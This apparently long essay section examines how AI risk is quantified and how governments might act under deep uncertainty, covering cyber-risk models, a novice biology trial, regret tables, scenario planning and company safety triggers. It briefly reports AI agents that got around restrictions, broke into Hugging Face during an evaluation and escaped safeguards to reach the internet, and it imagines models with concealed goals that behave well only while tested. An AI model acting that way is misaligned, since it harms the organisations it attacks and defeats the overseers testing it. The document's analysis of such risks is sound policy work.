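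To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. They assumed every step was necessary and estimated the chance of each, given success in the one before. They used past attacks and security reports to set a baseline for a world without useful AI. To estimate the effect of AI, they used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark built on 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

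This took a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These specialists covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small businesses, and each had to make 50 estimates for it. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

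Each model outputs a distribution of expected yearly losses in dollars. With the best AI available in October 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine models and below it in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's stated rationale was that existing AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the extreme values that had been raising the average, so the lower espionage figure doesn't show that AI makes spies less effective.

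Where Murray and colleagues could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts, the probabilities differed by no more than 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for how much AI would increase the total loss could be more than ten times Claude's. The human experts also disagreed with each other, and a few very high estimates pulled their average above the middle half of the results.

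Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, but they publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that it is hard to disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase attacks. These are good reasons to write the numbers down, but the models leave out any improvement in defences and measure only financial harm, so even accurate estimates would be little help in judging the risk of extinction.

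### Measuring one link

The weakest input to the cyber models is the estimate of what people can do with an AI, given its benchmark score. Experts have to guess this, but for some kinds of harm an experiment can measure it. In biology, the worry is that AI could give untrained people the laboratory skills to make something dangerous. AI models now outperform experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, but these tests do not show whether a beginner with an AI assistant can carry out the procedures in a laboratory.

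*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI help or the internet only. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already differ in skill from people who don't. The researchers also registered their plans in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only.

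Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate about a fifth as high with AI to one nearly three times as high. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their chances. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

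The trial is still valuable. Anyone who treated the written tests as a direct measure of how much AI helps beginners would probably have expected a large effect, but these results are hard to reconcile with a very large one. The trial also gives a reason to doubt that success on security puzzles predicts successful cyberattacks, until somebody tests that too.

But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and its result may not hold for those of late 2026. Newer models may be better at explaining practical work, and people may have become better at using them. The trial also did not measure how much AI helps someone who already has laboratory training. Even a precise measurement would cover only one step, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid being caught.

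Some links are impossible to test this way. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of top-level state hackers attacking espionage targets, and that a trial can only measure AI systems that already exist.

### Learning from incidents

Near misses can provide evidence where experiments can't. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got around restrictions and broke into other organisations' computers, provide data on the early steps of several routes to harm. If five incidents a year get past a company's first two safeguards, and the third fails one time in ten, the company should expect a serious accident about once every two years. This estimate again assumes that the third safeguard fails independently, but whatever defeated the first two may also make the third more likely to fail.

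Jackson and colleagues describe several problems with incident records. Developers tend to publicise successes more than failures, different sources report very different amounts of damage for the same kind of event, and it is often unclear whether AI or a person was responsible. Measuring the effect of AI will also become harder as more attackers use it, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare with.

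### Hazards that nobody has listed

Nobody can show that a list of risks is complete, however carefully analysts estimate the risks on it. Jackson and colleagues note that many current models may work as lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can help a company decide which known danger to deal with first, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release, since the missing hazards might matter more than the listed ones.

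Two teams could work separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 50, and the two teams have found 35 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But teams with similar training tend to notice the same hazards and miss the same ones, which makes the combined list look more complete than it is. Unlike a faulty valve, a capable AI system might also search for gaps in the safeguards.

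Most of these models also cannot be checked against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial tests, such as checking whether a model's conclusions change when its inputs vary within a plausible range. They also think agreement between different models can be useful even when their totals differ. For example, two models' estimates of expected damage might differ tenfold while both rank three safeguards in the same order. These criticisms carry some weight because two of Jackson's co-authors, Murray and Wisakanto, build such models themselves.

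### The step to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out one possible sequence: AI contributes to something dangerous, this has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and humanity neither preserves nor recovers what it needs to continue. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence. For existential safety, the largest gap is at the last step, between catastrophe and extinction. People live in many places and in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why the survivors could not adapt.

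People could also lose power permanently without a sudden disaster, by handing over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer had a realistic way of taking them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions is not enough to establish this outcome, because people may still be able to replace the systems or change the arrangement. They give no probability for either outcome.

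Laboratory trials, security tests and incidents so far all concern the early steps, so more of this evidence cannot remove the uncertainty about the last step, extinction. Suppose researchers established that the early steps had exactly a 10% chance of all happening, but the chance of extinction after that could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. The overall risk would still span a thousandfold range, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

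However, if a route to extinction requires an early step that has only a 1% chance of happening, the risk from that route cannot be above 1%. A safeguard that halves the chance of a necessary early step without changing the later ones also halves the risk from that route, however likely the last step is. Sienicki and Sienicki urge caution in applying this to the total risk, because there may be other routes, and one weakness may make several of them possible.

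## Making decisions when forecasts cannot be trusted

A government may have to decide whether to pay for a safeguard even though nobody can say how likely the disaster is. Often it only needs to know whether the probability is above a certain threshold. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that risk the policy removes, L the loss and C the policy's cost. The policy is worth adopting if p × r × L is greater than C, so the threshold is

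p* = C / (r × L)

The safety rule in the earlier example cost $10 billion and removed a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, roughly a year of world economic output. The table compares it with two more expensive policies that have the same effect, using the superforecasters' 0.4% and the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100:

| Cost of the policy | Threshold | If the risk is 0.4% | If the risk is 3% |
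|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $100 billion | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Reject | Reject |

Which group is right matters only for the decision about the $100 billion policy, so an official considering either of the other two policies can ignore the dispute.

How well a policy works matters as much as the size of the risk. Removing three-quarters of a 0.4% risk and removing a tenth of a 3% risk both lower the chance of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. An official who has settled on a probability still has to estimate what fraction of the risk a policy would remove, which may be just as hard.

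The $100 trillion figure is the least well-supported number here. Economists often value a risk to life by what people would pay to reduce it slightly, but this method works poorly when nobody would be left to compensate. Also counting all the people who might have lived in the future could make the loss a million times larger, which would make the threshold a million times lower. The $1 trillion policy would then be worth adopting against a risk of one in ten million.

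In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the possible loss is infinite. If extinction is an infinite loss, the calculation gives no way to choose between safety policies, since removing half the risk and removing a millionth of it both have infinite value. A policy that might backfire also has an infinite expected loss if there is even a small chance that it causes extinction, as a ban on AI research could by driving the work to less careful developers. Putting a finite limit on the loss makes the calculation usable again, but the result then depends largely on the limit chosen.

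### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or both. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for such cases. Planners start with some possible policies, use a computer to test each one in hundreds or thousands of futures, find the conditions in which it fails and revise it. Planners usually work the other way, deciding what is likely to happen and then looking for the best policy. With robust decision-making, people who disagree about which future is likely may still agree on a policy that does tolerably well in all of them.

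One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done in the same future. Suppose a government can either restrict the training of the most advanced AI now, or prepare by building test laboratories and emergency teams while leaving training alone. The invented losses below combine the cost of each policy with the harm AI later causes, so lower is better. "Short" means very powerful AI arrives within a few years, and "long" means it takes decades.

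| Policy | Loss if short | Loss if long | Regret if short | Regret if long | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare | 70 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Preparing is 40 worse than restricting if timelines are short, while restricting is 20 worse if they are long. A government that wants to minimize its worst-case regret will therefore restrict.

This rule does not use probabilities. Restricting has the lower average loss only if the chance of short timelines is above one in three. If that chance is 5%, the average loss is 49 for restricting and 32 for preparing, but the rule still leads to restricting.

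The choice can also depend on an option that nobody would pick. Suppose the government adds a third option, doing nothing, with a loss of 200 if timelines are short and zero if they are long. Zero is now the best result for long timelines, so the regrets there become 50 for restricting and 30 for preparing. The worst regrets are now 50 for restricting, 40 for preparing and 170 for doing nothing, so the government should switch from restricting to preparing.

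Extinction is a problem for this rule too, because if one box in the table contains an enormous loss, the rule selects whatever policy avoids that loss, however improbable the loss is. The rule is most useful for finding where each policy does badly, so that planners can improve that policy.

### Building contrasting futures

A useful table needs more than two futures, and somebody has to decide which ones to include. Scenario planning is a procedure for doing this:

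1. Choose the drivers, meaning uncertain features of the world that affect which policy is best.
2. Give each driver a few possible values and combine them into contrasting futures.
3. Test every policy in every future, and revise the policies that fail.

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposes using this procedure for existential risk from AI. In one of his examples, the drivers are how soon AGI arrives (in about five years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future) and how hard it is to make safe (easy, intermediate or hard), which together give nine futures. Considering the drivers together can change the conclusion. For example, someone who generally prefers AGI to arrive later might want it sooner if it turned out to be easy to make safe.

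In each future, planners ask whether a policy would block the ways a catastrophe could happen, which Katzke calls threat models. They also ask whether it would help realize a "theory of victory", an account of how humanity avoids the catastrophe. He thinks researchers have done much less work on theories of victory than on threat models.

The number of possible futures grows quickly as planners add drivers. Katzke describes a study of European competition law in which the drivers gave 486 combinations, so the researchers considered each driver separately. Kilian and colleagues had 14 drivers and more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios that matched clusters of the experts' forecasts. As Katzke points out, such scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them. Scenario planning still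 requires forecasts because, if a policy works in some futures and fails in others, somebody must judge which futures are more likely.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is one such exercise. For the original version, built in 2023 with more than 70 experts, the Office chose five drivers with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version has six drivers: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people use it, job losses and global cooperation. It again has five scenarios. None includes new action by the British government, so officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

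In two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows and capability gets the lowest score. But security scores 4 out of 5 in Slow Burn and only 2 in Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete and models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best. Suppose officials are considering a rule that leading companies must test their models before release. In Open Frontier, criminals could download a similar model from elsewhere. In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, the United States controls access to the best systems, so inspectors would know where to look, but those systems have concealed goals and might behave well only during the tests. Officials could therefore keep the rule, add defences against models that nobody can recall, and look for tests that a deceptive system could not easily pass.

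The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. Its claim that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty seems too strong. For example, laboratories could measure how much AI speeds up their research, and the results would be evidence for some of the scenarios over others.

The choice of scenarios can also bias the test. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published its own set in 2025. Its researchers began with 25 drivers, kept nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded many of these and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, explaining that misuse matters more for policy, not that those futures were unlikely. The resulting set is reasonable for preparing for misuse, but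 using it to decide whether to ban downloadable models would be unfair because it omits the futures in which a ban would do the least good.

### RAND's advice on forecasts

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a single date. They compare this with military planning for a conflict over Taiwan, where planners prepare for a serious possibility without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the paper's text under human review, and all three come from companies affected by its advice.

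The other main recommendation is to decide in advance which observable events should make a government reconsider its plans. These triggers should differ by policy. Demonstrated AI capabilities should trigger security measures, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Changes in jobs and wages can trigger measures for workers, but governments must set up the programmes beforehand, since that can take years. Support for research should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

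Sarma and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating these triggers as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and maxed out tests meant to stay difficult for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Their caution is sensible, but a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore.

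A good trigger would reduce the worst regret. Suppose the government in the regret table prepares now and restricts AI training only when a test shows a dangerous capability. If this policy has a loss of 40 with short timelines and 32 with long ones, its worst regret is 10 compared with the first two policies, or 32 if "do nothing" is also on the list. In both cases, every other policy has a larger worst regret. But if the trigger fires too late or the government ignores it, the loss with short timelines rises to about 70, the same as for preparing alone.

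### Can a trigger fire in time?

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards when tests show that a model's dangerous capabilities have reached a threshold. The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and the safeguards take six months. The capability will double one and a half times while the company builds them, so the threshold must be at about 35% of the dangerous level (1 / 2^1.5). If progress becomes twice as fast, the threshold must be at 12.5%. A threshold set before such a speed-up may therefore no longer give enough warning.

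Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR's report of 5 November 2026 estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, and the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it, even if AI had caused the entire speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

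The same day, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, outsiders learned of the warning nearly four months late.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company would soon report on where it stood against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told American financial regulators it had determined that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic explains that it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models,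 not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

The two statements are consistent, because a company can expect its next models to do more than its current ones. Acting on expectations also gives the company more time to respond. But someone must then forecast what the next models will be able to do, and observable triggers were supposed to reduce the need for such forecasts.

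OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. OpenAI announced this on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, limiting its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The designation led to stricter controls but did not stop the release. It came seven weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Those agents may not have been running on Astra, so the break-in doesn't prove that the designation was late. But it shows that a check just before release can come too late, because AI can cause harm while its developer is still testing it.

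### Does a trigger bind?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new policy abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally. Calvin also complains that a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

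The best argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, which could make everyone less safe. But companies are most tempted to skip a pause when a competitor is close behind, and that is when the new policy lets them skip it. CFG had already written in 2025 that it was unclear whether a company that crossed such a threshold without safeguards would stop or find a way to continue.

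Companies sometimes slow down without a binding rule. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, at a cost to its competitive position, after a model got around safeguards to reach the internet. An incident, rather than a capability threshold, caused that pause. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic promised a longer delay if its security was not good enough by January. These decisions are better evidence of caution than a written promise, but the companies can decide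 differently next time.

Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, but Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the law should do. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), Anthropic proposed letting California's attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, including its internal use and further development. An independent review would first have to confirm the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises.

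A shutdown mechanism can work faster than a court. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so it would probably have ended before any hearing. But under OpenAI's proposal, the developer has to notice the problem and decide to act, and it may have a commercial reason to wait. A court can overrule a reluctant company when the danger develops over weeks or months. The two proposals could work together. However, OpenAI points out that a developer may be unable to shut down copies of a downloadable model on other people's computers.

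### Early restriction or resilience

Governments can restrict AI development early, or they can build resilience by making society better able to withstand whatever AI does. Resilience includes repairing software flaws, watching for new diseases and keeping backups of essential systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

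The best argument for resilience is that people can support it without agreeing on a probability. Let B be the benefit that a policy brings even if AI never threatens a catastrophe. The threshold then becomes

p* = (C − B) / (r × L)

Suppose a programme to repair software in hospitals and power stations costs $100 billion and prevents $120 billion in losses from ordinary crime. It is worth paying for even if the risk from AI is zero, so the decision doesn't depend on whether that risk is 0.4% or 3%.

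A reader of their essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. That is a good test, and resilience may fail it. Fixing software flaws would help against criminals who use AI and might slow a dangerous AI system. But if humanity could not stop such a system, as with Critch and Krueger's prepotent AI, surviving the first attack would not be enough. Resilience also takes time to build, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would come too late under the shortest timelines.

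The best argument for restricting AI is that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but nobody can reverse extinction. If decisive evidence might arrive only after the danger has become uncontrollable, it makes sense to restrict AI before the evidence is conclusive. But restrictions do harm that is hard to see. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that favour large companies over new ones, obstacles to defensive uses of AI, and research that never happens. They also warn that the mere possibility of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Because rules can favour large companies, their support for new rules deserves some suspicion. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) quotes one commenter who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI want federal protection from their competitors. A company's self-interest doesn't show that a rule is bad, but it is a good reason for independent people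 to design it.

A restriction can also be narrow. Amodei proposes that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Researchers would have that time to study the model and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. According to InfoQ, Amodei considers 14 days long enough to stop a new model from immediately working on its successor.

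The length of the wait before a company can use a new model for research matters a great deal. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would take up a third of the time between models. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, one or two newer models would usually be ready before the company could use the first. The longer wait would slow the feedback loop much more, but it would also give a company that ignored the rule a much larger advantage, so it is better suited to a law than to a voluntary promise.

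A waiting period can be worthwhile even if extinction is thought unlikely, because it is temporary and lets the public keep using existing models. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence. Resilience is the easier choice where it pays for itself, but it cannot replace restrictions as protection against irreversible harms.

Governments also need time to create legal powers to restrict AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that it is too early to give up on legislation, even though some people expect AI to be able to train its own successors by the summer of 2027. It reports that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A legal power to suspend a model imposes fairly little burden while nobody uses it. If a government waits to create one until a model has crossed a dangerous threshold,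 the law may not be in place until months later.
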